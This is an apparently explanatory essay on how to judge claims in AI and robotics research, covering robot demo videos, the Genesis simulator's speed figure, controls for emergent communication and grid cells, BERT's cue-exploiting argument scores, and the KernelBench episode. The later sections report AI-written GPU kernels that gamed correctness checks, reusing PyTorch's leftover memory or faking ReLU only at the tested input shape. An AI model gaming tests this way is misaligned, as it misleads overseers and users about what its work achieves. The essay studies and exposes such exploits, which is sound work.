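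The Toronto student's team had a robot that sometimes stopped halfway through a doorway and tried to open the door again. Its policy was replanning at every step, with no record of what it had just done. For no particular reason, the team had it carry out 50 actions before replanning, and its success rate on navigation tasks rose from roughly 30% to 100%. The team attributed the failures to constant replanning only after seeing this result. The improvement is much better evidence for that explanation than any footage of the robot in the doorway, although the post doesn't give the number of trials.

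The same post claims that the robot showed emergent behaviour after training on 22 tasks. When the robot failed to grasp an object, it would back away and try again, which the post says no training demonstration contained. A video can confirm that the robot retried, but showing that the behaviour was new would require searching the thousands of training examples for a retry.

### 430,000 times faster than real time

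In December 2024, a team of robotics researchers released Genesis, an open-source physics simulator. They reported that it could simulate a Franka robotic arm at more than 43 million frames per second on a single graphics card, 430,000 times faster than real time. This figure was disputed, and it was easy to misread without knowing what was happening on the screen. The Decoder's *"Genesis" speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430,000x faster than reality* called the speed Genesis's most impressive feature and reported that an AI system could gain the equivalent of ten years of training in an hour.

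At 43 million frames per second and 430,000 times real time, each simulated second contains 100 frames. The 43 million is a total across many copies of the arm running in parallel, so no single arm would go through 430,000 seconds of activity in one second. According to Simulately's *Genesis*, which summarises the developers' tests, the total rises in proportion to the number of copies, up to more than 32,768. If 32,768 copies shared 43 million frames per second, each would run at about 1,300 frames per second, or 13 times real time. The total makes sense as a measure for training, because a policy can learn from thousands of copies at once.

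The arm in the headline test also stood still and touched nothing. Simulators slow down when they have to calculate contact between objects, and robots that learn to walk or grasp are in contact with something most of the time. A robot would also learn little from standing still, even for ten years, so the test is a poor guide to how quickly users could train one.

Stone Tao, a developer of the competing simulator ManiSkill, remeasured the speed and concluded that Genesis was 150 times slower than claimed. That would reduce it to about 290,000 frames per second, or 2,900 times real time. Tao accepted that Genesis's developers had probably compared simulators fairly by running the same scene in each, but objected that the scene was too easy for the result to be useful. The developers of Isaac Gym, an earlier simulator, had tested it on three environments that all involved multiple collisions.

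The Genesis team replied with a much longer performance report and published its test scripts. The team confirmed that the headline number came from a static scene and responded to the claim that Genesis was 150 times slower. It also added tests with random movement, continuous collisions, walking robots, and grippers holding balls and cubes. In one test, where a gripper held an object while following a simple path, Genesis ran up to 8.8 times faster than ManiSkill.

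The 430,000 figure compares Genesis with real time, while the 8.8 figure compares it with a competing simulator. Someone choosing a simulator needs the second kind of comparison, preferably on a scene like the one they plan to use. Tao works on ManiSkill and the Genesis team was testing its own software, so neither side was neutral, and the 8.8 is best read as a favourable result for Genesis on one task.

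The longer report narrowed the claim but did not withdraw it. A project description that includes news from August 2025 still advertises 43 million frames per second for Genesis. In a more recent article, *The role of simulation in scalable robotics*, Genesis AI, the company behind the successor Genesis World, makes the more modest claim that evaluating robot policies in simulation now runs two orders of magnitude faster than the slow, noisy process it replaced. The article also says that a simulator is trustworthy for a given policy when the policy behaves and performs the same way in simulation and in reality.

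### How a real success can mislead

An unedited clip of a robot completing a task proves that it did so once, under the conditions of that recording. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI company Anthropic, tested general-purpose language models as robot controllers. One of its clips shows Claude Opus 4.6 picking up an object with a simulated arm and putting it somewhere else. Each model attempted this kind of task 200 times, and success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%.

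Berman and colleagues publish these rates alongside the clip, and they label another clip as the model's best run. Without that information, viewers couldn't tell how rare success was. A robot that succeeds 5.5% of the time has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 13 attempts, and a 95% chance in 53. If a company films 53 attempts and releases only the best one, the clip may look the same as one from a robot that almost never fails, so genuine footage can still mislead viewers about the robot's reliability.

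A clip also shows only one starting position. Several models could write programs that made a simulated four-legged robot stand up, but when the researchers included starting positions in which the robot lay on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand. They also reset the robot between attempts at balancing, and only a few models ever balanced it robustly on the first try.

A video's playback speed can also hide how slowly a controller reacts. When models controlled the joints of a legged robot directly, Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the model chose each command. Balancing in real time would take about 83 commands per second, but the models could produce only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The pauses were meant to show what faster models could do, which is a reasonable thing to measure. But a video that cut them out would show the robot reacting hundreds of times faster than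 its controller could.

A video may not show who is controlling the robot. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks by having people operate robots remotely. Five of the tasks used a humanoid, which people controlled with a virtual-reality headset to do things such as fold a towel and hang up keys. The team then trained five policies on the demonstrations and gave each policy 25 trials per task. No policy completed any of the humanoid tasks even once.

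A clip from the demonstrations would therefore show the same robot, in the same place, doing something none of the policies could do. No one is known to have presented these recordings as autonomous behaviour, but a viewer would need a label to tell the difference.

A clip can also mislead by ending too early. In the same study, a policy called MolmoAct2 got a laptop at least almost closed in 24 of 25 trials, but fully closed it in only seven. A video that stopped a moment early would make most of the failures look like successes.

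### Counting the trials

The best recent evaluations try to prevent these errors by deciding in advance how many trials to run and how to set them up. The Toyota team ran 1,800 trials on real robots, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. Before each trial, the evaluator saw a picture of the intended scene laid over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched, so every policy started from the same arrangement. The policies ran in random order, and the evaluator didn't know which one was running. These steps made it harder to favour one policy with an easier start or a more generous score.

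Scoring still required judgement. Other reviewers checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of cases. On the more detailed questions about what the robot had done, they disagreed 6.25% of the time.

Fifty trials are more than is usual in robotics but still leave a lot of uncertainty. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 trials and 16 with 10. If two equally good policies each get 10 trials, a gap of 20 points between them could easily be luck. The Toyota team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because they run too few trials. It also points out that researchers can raise or lower a success rate by changing the task's difficulty, so it puts more weight on comparisons between policies than on the rates themselves.

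The team's own results have limits that more trials of the same policies wouldn't remove. The statistics don't account for differences between training runs, which can be large, as the experiments with small transformers showed. After the real-world trials, the team also discovered an error in how it had processed the training data. Repeating the trials would have cost too much, so the team checked the error's effect in simulation and found that it was small under normal conditions.

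Other researchers have tried to test robots in more varied places. *RoboArena* (2025) collected more than 600 comparisons of seven policies on real robots. Evaluators chose their own tasks and environments, but the tests were double-blind. Nguyen and colleagues used a similar method on a larger scale. Over 41 days in September and October 2026, they collected 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, homes and factories. For each comparison, an evaluator chose a task, and two unidentified systems attempted it in turn from the same setup.

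Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are general-purpose models, made more progress on average than the specialised robot policies they were compared with. A headline saying so would be accurate and impressive, but none of the systems did the tasks reliably. No system of either kind succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of the six task categories. Across all systems, the success rate was 30.7% on the easiest tasks and 0.4% on the hardest.

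Results also varied greatly between tasks. After training on the demonstrations, a policy called LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in its holder in another 25. A clip of either task alone would badly misrepresent the policy. Even these scores leave some doubt about its true success rates. A robot that succeeds 89% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 25 trials, and one that succeeds 11% of the time would have the same chance of failing in all 25.

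Low scores need the same scrutiny as high ones. The Toyota team was surprised that its policies were better at turning a mug the right way up in reality than in simulation, where conditions should have been easier. In the real trials, a person decided when to stop the robot, but the simulator stopped after a fixed time, even if the robot was about to succeed. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real trials, the success rate fell to a similarly low level, so the limit had probably made slow policies look incapable. Complete recordings let researchers apply a new time limit or a stricter definition of success without running the robot again.

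## Experiments that test claims of emergent language and representations

To test whether messages between two AI agents mean anything, researchers have to replace the messages, or whatever the messages are about, and see whether the agents still succeed at their task. Even a complete recording of the agents solving the task together would not show this. This kind of experiment is called a control. Critics have used controls to test claims that agents invented a language, that networks trained to navigate developed brain-like cells, that a model understood arguments, and that groups of language models formed social conventions. In these claims, "emergent" mostly means that something arose without anyone designing it, rather than that it appeared as models grew.

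### Agents that communicate about noise

In 2017, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni trained two neural networks to play a guessing game with photographs. The sender saw two pictures, knew which was the target, and chose one symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver saw the symbol and the same pictures in random order, and guessed the target. The team could not clearly tell from the agents' use of symbols whether they stood for concepts such as "beaver", so they made the game harder by showing the agents different pictures of the same two concepts. A sender looking at one beaver now had to help a receiver looking at another. The team reported preliminary evidence that the symbols in this version had conceptual meanings.

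Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both games and then replaced the pictures with random noise. Noise contains no beavers, so agents whose symbols depended on concepts should have been reduced to guessing, which gives 50%. They did much better than that:

| Training | Tested on same pictures | Tested on different pictures | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
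| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The sender's and receiver's internal representations also came to match each other closely while drifting away from what the pictures showed. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the data the agents received, but −0.27 in the sender's representation. The similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents had extracted no concept-level information, but the noise test supports only the slightly weaker conclusion that the agents could succeed without it. Agents trained on different pictures scored 83% when the sender and receiver saw different photographs, so they must have used something that pictures of the same concept have in common, though not necessarily anything a person would recognise as the concept.

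The agents did coordinate, but after this result there was no longer good reason to think that their symbols worked like words. Baroni worked on both the 2017 paper and the test that found the problem.

### Messages that nobody uses

A sender's messages can be informative even if the other agent ignores them. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and positive listening if at least one message from another agent would change its behaviour.

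They measured signalling mainly by speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) ln [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

This measure is zero if the message gives no information about the action. To measure listening, they proposed the causal influence of communication, which applies the same kind of formula to one agent's message and the other agent's action, but the researcher changes the message while keeping everything else in the round fixed.

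Suppose agent A goes left or right equally often, and always sends "x" before going left and "y" before going right. Agent B goes left 70% of the time, whatever message it receives. The two message-action pairs that occur for A each have a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.25 if message and action were unrelated. A's speaker consistency is 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25), or about 0.69, the highest possible value for two actions.

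To test B, a researcher sends it "x" and "y" equally often. The probability that B receives "x" and turns left is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, the same as if the message and the turn were unrelated. This is also true of the other three combinations, so every logarithm is ln 1 and the causal influence is zero. Although A signals perfectly, its messages don't affect what B does.

The researcher has to change the message because a correlation between agent A's message and agent B's action could be misleading. If both agents could see a traffic light and went left on green, A's message would predict B's action in every round. Swapping the message would show that B was responding only to the light.

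Lowe and colleagues found this pattern in trained agents. In each round of their games, two agents saw a new table of rewards, exchanged messages and chose actions. When each agent had two possible actions, average speaker consistency was 0.20, well above that of random messages. It was still 0.20 when the researchers trained agents with each message replaced by a random one before delivery, even though neither agent could have learned anything from what the other sent.

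The correlation between messages and actions came from the network's design. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message, so information about the action leaked into the message. Speaker consistency fell to 0.03 when the researchers used separate networks for actions and messages. It was 0.17 when they kept the shared layers but didn't train the message output.

Changing the message had almost no effect in most test games. In 89% of the two-action games, causal influence was within 2% of its minimum. (In Lowe and colleagues' calculation, the minimum is the logarithm of the number of possible messages rather than zero, so it is 1.386 for four messages.) The agents also had little reason to listen, because the reward table already gave them most of the information the messages could carry. The experiment shows that signalling can appear without listening, but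 not that this is common, and Lowe and colleagues don't claim that it is.

Agents can fail when the channel is switched off for reasons other than losing useful information, so this test alone doesn't show that they were communicating. A network that has always received messages may behave erratically when they are all set to zero. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, notes that the extra capacity of the channel's architecture may help agents learn even if they never use the channel to communicate.

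### Grid cells and the choice of output

Mammals have neurons called grid cells, which fire when the animal reaches any point in a triangular lattice covering the area it is exploring. Along with place cells, which fire at particular locations, they help the animal know where it is. Several teams trained neural networks in path integration, which means working out a position by adding up movements, and found units with similar lattices. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues reported in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that networks develop hexagonal grid cells when they learn this task and their units can't have negative firing rates. If such networks generally develop grid cells, path integration might explain why brains have them.

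In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings. Nearly 90% learned the task, but only about 10% of those had even one grid-like unit, according to *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), an article from the McGovern Institute, where Fiete works.

The most important setting was the format in which the network had to report its position. Grid cells did not appear when the network gave two coordinates, or a distance and an angle. They also did not appear when it had many output units, each most active when the simulated animal was at that unit's assigned location, with activity falling off around it in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) bump. Lattices appeared when the researchers subtracted a wide bump from a narrow one, so that each output unit had a peak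 surrounded by a ring of suppression.

The subtraction matters because the network tends to build its internal units from the strongest patterns in the outputs it is trained to produce. Fourier analysis describes a shape as a sum of waves. In a bump of width σ, the strength of a wave with frequency k is proportional to e^(−σ²k²/2), which is greatest at k = 0, a flat pattern that never repeats. If a researcher subtracts a bump that is twice as wide and has the same total, the strength becomes

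e^(−σ²k²/2) − e^(−2σ²k²)

This is zero at k = 0 and greatest at about k = 0.96/σ, which corresponds to a wave that repeats every 6.5σ. For a width of σ = 12 cm, the pattern repeats every 78 cm. The grid spacing in the trained networks also grew with the width of the output units. The spacing therefore reflected a setting the programmer had chosen and couldn't serve as a prediction about the brain.

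Schaeffer and colleagues also took the settings that worked best and made the output units more like real place cells, with several preferred locations each and a range of sizes. The networks tracked their position as accurately as before, but the grid cells disappeared. This is better evidence than the 10% figure, which depends on the settings the researchers included. They concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grid cells, so a broader search might well have found a lower percentage.

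The figure also depends on what counts as a grid cell. Researchers calculate a grid score from the symmetry of a unit's activity map, and Schaeffer and colleagues counted a network as possibly having grid cells if a single unit scored above 0.8. This rule is lenient because if each of 1,024 units had a 0.1% chance of passing by luck, 64% of networks would have at least one that passed. Almost no networks would qualify by luck if a tenth of the units had to pass. Some units also scored highly because their maps had a triangular shape, without a repeating lattice.

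Comparing a network's grid score with a baseline is more informative than checking it against a fixed threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated grid scores for smoothed random noise and found that networks with Gaussian outputs scored no higher.

Sorscher and colleagues answered within weeks. In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), they argued that their theory had already predicted when grid cells would and wouldn't appear, and that the new simulations agreed with it. They had set out that theory, which uses the mathematics of pattern formation, in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*. On this view, networks confirm the theory when they fail to develop grids with other outputs. The summary of their later article mentions the centre-surround shape, but its headline finding mentions only path integration and nonnegative firing.

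Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, replied that the theory is about the outputs and has little to do with navigation. Their best evidence was a result from Sorscher and colleagues, who had trained a simple network on the same outputs without any information about movement and found that it too could develop grid-like units. The two teams also disagreed about how robust the grids were. Sorscher and colleagues had shown grids across output widths of 11 to 13 cm, while Schaeffer and colleagues varied the width from 8 to 20 cm and found that small changes could make the grids disappear.

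Both teams accept that the choice of output matters. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the headline's: networks can develop grid cells when they learn path integration with certain outputs, but path integration alone is not enough. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, told the McGovern Institute that networks have so many parameters that reproducing a known result isn't very surprising. Predicting something not yet observed in the brain would be much better evidence.

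### How BERT scored 77% on arguments

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a system sees a claim and a reason, and must choose which of two assumptions connects them. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The reason supports the claim if we assume that other search engines don't redirect to Google, but not if we assume that they all do.

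In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) tested BERT, a 2018 language model. Its best score in 20 training runs was 77%, close to the 80% average for untrained people. This comparison makes BERT look closer to human performance than it was, because its median score was 71% and people with training averaged 91%. Even so, 77% was suspiciously high for a model that hadn't been given the background knowledge the questions required.

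Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the pairs of assumptions alone, with no claim or reason. Its best run still scored 71%, even though there was no longer an argument to understand. The strongest single clue they found was the word "not". When only one of the two assumptions contained "not", that assumption was the right answer 61% of the time across the whole dataset, but only 52% of the time on the test questions. Following this rule on the test questions and guessing on the rest would score about 51.5%, so BERT must have combined many such clues.

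Niven and Kao made the clues useless by balancing them, without deleting any words. They copied each question, reversed the claim and swapped the correct answer. When the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, for example, the assumption about redirecting becomes the correct answer. A rule that uses only the assumptions now gets one question in each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores exactly 50%. On the balanced questions, BERT averaged 50% and never scored above 53%.

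The researchers concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That seems right for BERT trained on their 1,210 questions, which were full of statistical clues to the answers, but it doesn't establish that BERT couldn't have learned more from better questions. BERT scored above chance when the training data included reversed claims, but the researchers attributed this to other statistical patterns linking claims and assumptions.

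Niven and Kao had produced the 77% themselves and published it with the explanation, so nobody had to withdraw a claim. The finding no longer describes the best language models. Later models do far better on reasoning tests in general, and the strongest can prove new mathematical theorems, which they could not do from word clues alone. A high score on the original questions would still be weak evidence of understanding, because those questions still contain the clues. The balanced questions are a better test, but they have been public since 2019, so a recent model may have been trained on them.

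### Do language models form conventions or remember them?

In the naming game, players meet in random pairs, and each picks a name from a list. They gain points if they pick the same one and lose points if they don't. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of a language model play this game with ten letters as the names. Each player could see its last five rounds, and its instructions mentioned only a single partner. With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by about round 15, while Llama 2 took longer.

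Consensus alone is little evidence of what language models can do, because a simple mathematical model of the naming game, with no language model in it, reached agreement in much the same way.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. First, the simulation's code cut a player's list to the matching word after each success, which made further matches on that word more likely. Their second and main objection was that the models' training data included descriptions of such games, so the models might be reproducing known results. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that players should repeat a successful choice, but fewer correctly predicted how the whole game would end.

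Those answers show that the models had relevant knowledge, but not that they used it when they played. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues defended the list-cutting rule as a standard part of the game. The rule helps a pair to agree, but different pairs can agree on different words. They also asked several models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, and the models always answered one opponent. One model had recommended to Barrie and Törnberg that a player stick permanently to its first successful word, which would make it harder for the group to agree.

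The original data give some support to this argument. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a first-round match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. If every player always did this, looking only at its latest round, two players who disagreed would swap letters, and the number using each letter would never change. The group's agreement must therefore come from the exceptions or from how models use longer histories.

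Flint Ashery and colleagues had also reported that groups favoured particular letters even when individual players had no initial preference. Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in its first round and 56.3% by its third. They call this a collective bias, though they traced it by giving a single model different histories. After one sequence of two mismatches, the model chose M 85% of the time, but when the letters were reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time. This could equally be called an individual bias that appears only once a player has some history.

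The researchers' best evidence against memorisation comes from groups that switched letters after agreeing on one. A model reproducing a memorised story about reaching consensus should have kept to the agreed letter. But when the researchers added players who always used the other letter, the whole group could switch to it. The share of such players needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned an established letter even without them.

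This makes it unlikely that the models were replaying a known outcome for the group. They could still have learned from their training data how to play each round, because a player that copies its partner after a mismatch will also follow a stubborn minority. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept this possibility and don't think it matters. They call a pattern "emergent" if it spreads through a group from local interactions, with no central direction, and their claim still holds under that definition.

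Barrie and Törnberg want to know whether the models organise themselves as people do or merely imitate descriptions of people. No experiment in this exchange can distinguish the two. They suggest inventing a game that no model could have read about, and doubt that disguising a familiar one with unusual symbols would work. They note that experiments on people have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

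### What it means to pass a control

A control can rule out one explanation and still leave several others. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, turn on the spot and hop, in repeated cycles. They grouped the units in its network that tended to be active together, and found that the largest group in each layer changed less between behaviours than the rest. The gap averaged 16.9 percentage points on their measure of persistence. As a control, they trained other robots only to walk, for the same number of phases, and found a much weaker separation between the largest group and the rest.

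The control makes it unlikely that the stable group was just a result of long training. It doesn't show that the group is a "self", the researchers' name for the largest group. The group might represent the robot's body, but it might also represent the ground, gravity or anything else the three behaviours share. One way to find out would be to change only the length of the robot's legs. The researchers left experiments that disable particular groups to future work.

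Some claims of emergent communication have passed the test that Lowe and colleagues' agents failed. In *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020), a listener that received messages did better than an agent without communication, which succeeded 50% of the time. The listener's causal influence score reached 1.0, which the paper describes as extreme sensitivity to the messages. This is good evidence that the listener used them.

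Positive listening is still a weak requirement, because an agent meets it if a single message changes its behaviour. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) proposes a stricter version that also considers how sensitive the agent is to different messages. An agent could pass that test too with symbols unrelated to human concepts. The receivers in the photograph game depended on the sender's symbols to find the target, and they could still find it when the pictures were noise.

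## Announcements that were withdrawn or corrected

Outsiders who can run the code or look up the answers can often test an announcement without designing an experiment. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write fast code for graphics processors (GPUs). The company claimed speedups "as high as 10—100x" over standard code, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Two days after publishing its report, Sakana apologised because some of the code had cheated on the test.

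### What Sakana measured

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs a calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, by splitting it among thousands of threads. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing kernels. Few AI researchers write their own, and most use PyTorch, a software library that calls kernels specialists have already tuned. A faster kernel that gives the same answers would save time and electricity wherever people use that calculation.

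Sakana tested its system on KernelBench, a 250-task benchmark from Stanford researchers. Each task supplies PyTorch code, and the system has to write a kernel that does the same job faster. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short chains of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that wrote 40 kernels for each task, four at a time, and showed the language models some of the fastest correct ones before they wrote the next batch. The team checked that a kernel was correct by comparing its output with PyTorch's, allowing for small rounding differences. They calculated the speedup by dividing PyTorch's running time by the kernel's.

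This procedure favours any kernel that passes the check without doing the work, because such a kernel will usually be the fastest. If each of the 40 kernels had a 1% chance of passing this way, there would be a 33% chance that at least one did. The system would then report that kernel as its best and might use it as an example for later attempts.

The headline figure was also a maximum. The median speedup was 1.34 across all 250 tasks and 1.52, the figure in the report's abstract, across the 186 tasks on which the kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch. Some coverage did not distinguish the maximum from the typical speedup. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, wrote that the company claimed its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster on common operations.

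### How an empty kernel could pass

A Twitter user, @main_horse, tested the published kernels and found that some had avoided the correctness check. A forum commenter, porridgeraisin, explained how. The test ran PyTorch's version first. When PyTorch finishes with a block of memory, it keeps the block for reuse but doesn't erase it. The AI-written code then requested a block of the same size and received the one PyTorch had just used, which still contained the right answer, so it could return that block without calculating anything.

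The task in the commenter's example was to multiply two matrices and set everything above the diagonal to zero. Suppose the first matrix has rows (1, 0) and (2, 3), and the second has rows (4, 0) and (5, 6). Their product has rows (4, 0) and (23, 18). The number above the diagonal is already zero, so the leftover product is the complete answer.

Running the AI-written kernel before the PyTorch one would have exposed this exploit, but testing more random inputs would not have, because PyTorch would have left the right answer in memory each time. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) identifies the running order as a flaw in KernelBench. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists empty kernels that reuse memory among the common exploits.

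Sakana responded on 22 February in a statement preserved on *AI CUDA Engineer*, a page on a note-sharing site. The company credited @main_horse and said that the memory exploit had worked "in a number of cases" and that the system could also exploit the benchmark's tasks in other ways. It apologised to readers, said it had made its tests more robust, and promised to revise the paper. The revised report describes the exploit as affecting "a small percentage of cases".

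The team already had some warning. According to Halfacree, Sakana had thrown out some early results after discovering that the system was reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had published a review of KernelBench on 14 February, six days before the date on Sakana's report, and filtered out about 40 flawed tasks. Lange and colleagues cite that review but kept all 250 tasks to compare their results with earlier ones. They say they checked their top kernels for trivial or exploitative code.

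In *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia article, Ha's new estimate of the gain is "closer to the 10% to 100% level". That is a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times, in line with the medians in Sakana's own report.

### Tasks that needed almost no work

In September 2025, much of the same team published a more thorough correction that also addressed badly designed tasks, which closing the memory loophole doesn't fix. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., 2025) introduced a new benchmark, robust-kbench, and listed 88 of the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2 of KernelBench that the team considered compromised.

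In the February report's charts of highlights for those two levels, the system beat PyTorch by a factor of more than ten on four of 50 tasks, and all four are on the September lists.

The largest speedup, 129 times, was on a task that normalises groups of numbers so that they average zero and then takes the average, so the correct answer is always zero. Another task, with a speedup of 85 times, applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. The list in this task has only one number, so the result is always 1. In the September experiments, a kernel for the same task simply wrote 1 as the output and ran 124 times faster than PyTorch.

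These shortcuts are mathematically correct for every input, unlike an empty kernel that copies PyTorch's answer. A stricter correctness check couldn't catch them, because the fault is in the task. They show that a language model can simplify an expression, which is useful, but not that it can make a GPU do a convolution 100 times faster.

A 57-fold speedup on multiplying by a diagonal matrix is harder to judge. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, so multiplying by it only rescales the rows of the other matrix. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, that takes a million multiplications, while the ordinary method takes a billion. KernelBench's PyTorch code used the ordinary method. The kernel did run faster than that code, but a programmer could have got much of the gain by rewriting the PyTorch.

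*KernelFoundry* (2026), a later paper on AI-written kernels, argues that tasks like this don't need to be removed, since every system is measured against the same inefficient baseline. That is a good reason to keep them for comparing systems, but the results don't show how much faster a well-written PyTorch program could become.

The dispute affects the size of the correction. Most of the 88 tasks are on the lists only because a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged their PyTorch code inefficient. *KernelFoundry* found on closer inspection that some of these judgements were wrong. It also considers another criterion too strict, and would keep 223 of KernelBench's 250 tasks without these two criteria.

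### What the later averages cover

For their September paper, Lange and colleagues ran a new version of their system, with newer language models, on the 200 tasks. The average speedup was 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded the compromised tasks. These figures describe new kernels and leave out Level 3, so they are not a retest of the February kernels.

If the 3.13 speedup is an ordinary mean over 200 tasks, a few results can account for much of it. The paper shows two kernels as examples of cheating, with speedups of 51 and 124, which together would add 0.87 to the mean. On the same assumption, the 88 excluded tasks had an average speedup of about 5.2.

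The smaller figure is still an improvement over PyTorch. On robust-kbench, which checks kernels under several settings, the system achieved speedups of up to 2.5 times in the forward pass, which computes a network's output. It did less well on the backward pass, which training also requires. For two simpler operations, the advantage shrank when the researchers changed the input size, so the kernels had partly adapted to the sizes used during the search.

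Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, tested seven language models in May 2026 and found that GPT-5.5 performed best. Its average speedup was 1.43 under the standard rules but 0.88 under stricter ones, so a typical kernel took about 14% longer than PyTorch under the stricter rules.

Both figures are geometric means, which treat doubling and halving the speed as equal and opposite and reduce the influence of extreme results. For example, speedups of 2 and 0.5 have a geometric mean of 1 but an ordinary mean of 1.25. The average covers the problems that GPT-5.5 solved, out of 247 from all three levels, and uses the fastest correct kernel from five attempts. The researchers excluded three problems because their answer was always zero, including the one on which Sakana had reported a speedup of 129.

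| Work | Kernels | Looser figure | Stricter figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lange and colleagues, February 2025 | AI CUDA Engineer | 1.52 (median of 186 successes) | 1.34 (median of all 250 tasks) |
| Lange and colleagues, September 2025 | A later version of the system | 3.13 (average of 200 tasks) | 1.49 (compromised tasks excluded) |
| Zhang and colleagues, July 2026 | GPT-5.5, best of five attempts | 1.43 (geometric mean, standard rules) | 0.88 (faster baseline and hidden tests) |

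KernelBench drew its test inputs from numbers between 0 and 1, so Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiplied those inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. These tests caught a kernel that GPT-5.5 had written for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Because ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, the kernel simply returned the original inputs and appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch. It did this only when the input had exactly the shape used in the test and otherwise computed ReLU correctly, so tests with inputs of other shapes would have missed the exploit.

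The other change was to the baseline. Recent Nvidia GPUs can multiply matrices much faster if they first round the numbers to a less precise format called TF32. PyTorch users can turn this on with one line of code, but KernelBench had left it off. An AI-written kernel that used TF32 could look fast simply because the baseline didn't use it.

The new baseline contributed more to the fall from 1.43 to 0.88 than reward hacking did. At Level 2, turning on TF32 in the baseline reduced GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then reduced it only to 0.85. At Level 1, where the operations are simpler and easier to fake, the hidden tests reduced the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline reduced it further to 0.90.

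The new baseline is a fair comparison for people who already use TF32. Someone who needs full precision would leave TF32 off, but should also reject kernels that use it. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues ran both the baseline and the kernels in BF16, another low-precision format, for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default. GPT-5.5's average at Level 2 was then 1.63.

The 0.88 figure is weak evidence that language models can't write fast kernels. Even under the stricter rules, GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems. The models also had to write each kernel without feedback, whereas a human programmer would run the code and revise it. Zhang and colleagues expect feedback to improve the results.

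Speedups also depend on the hardware. *KernelBenchX* (2026) found a median speedup of 1.0008 for correct AI-written kernels, which is no real improvement, but the share that ran slower than PyTorch varied from 18% on A100 GPUs to 76% on L20 GPUs.

Even the hardened test missed some exploits. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual review confirmed that four of them were exploits. KernelBench's developers have also repaired many of its tasks and advise users to inspect any high-scoring kernel and check whether its speed is physically possible.

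### Two guesses for each text

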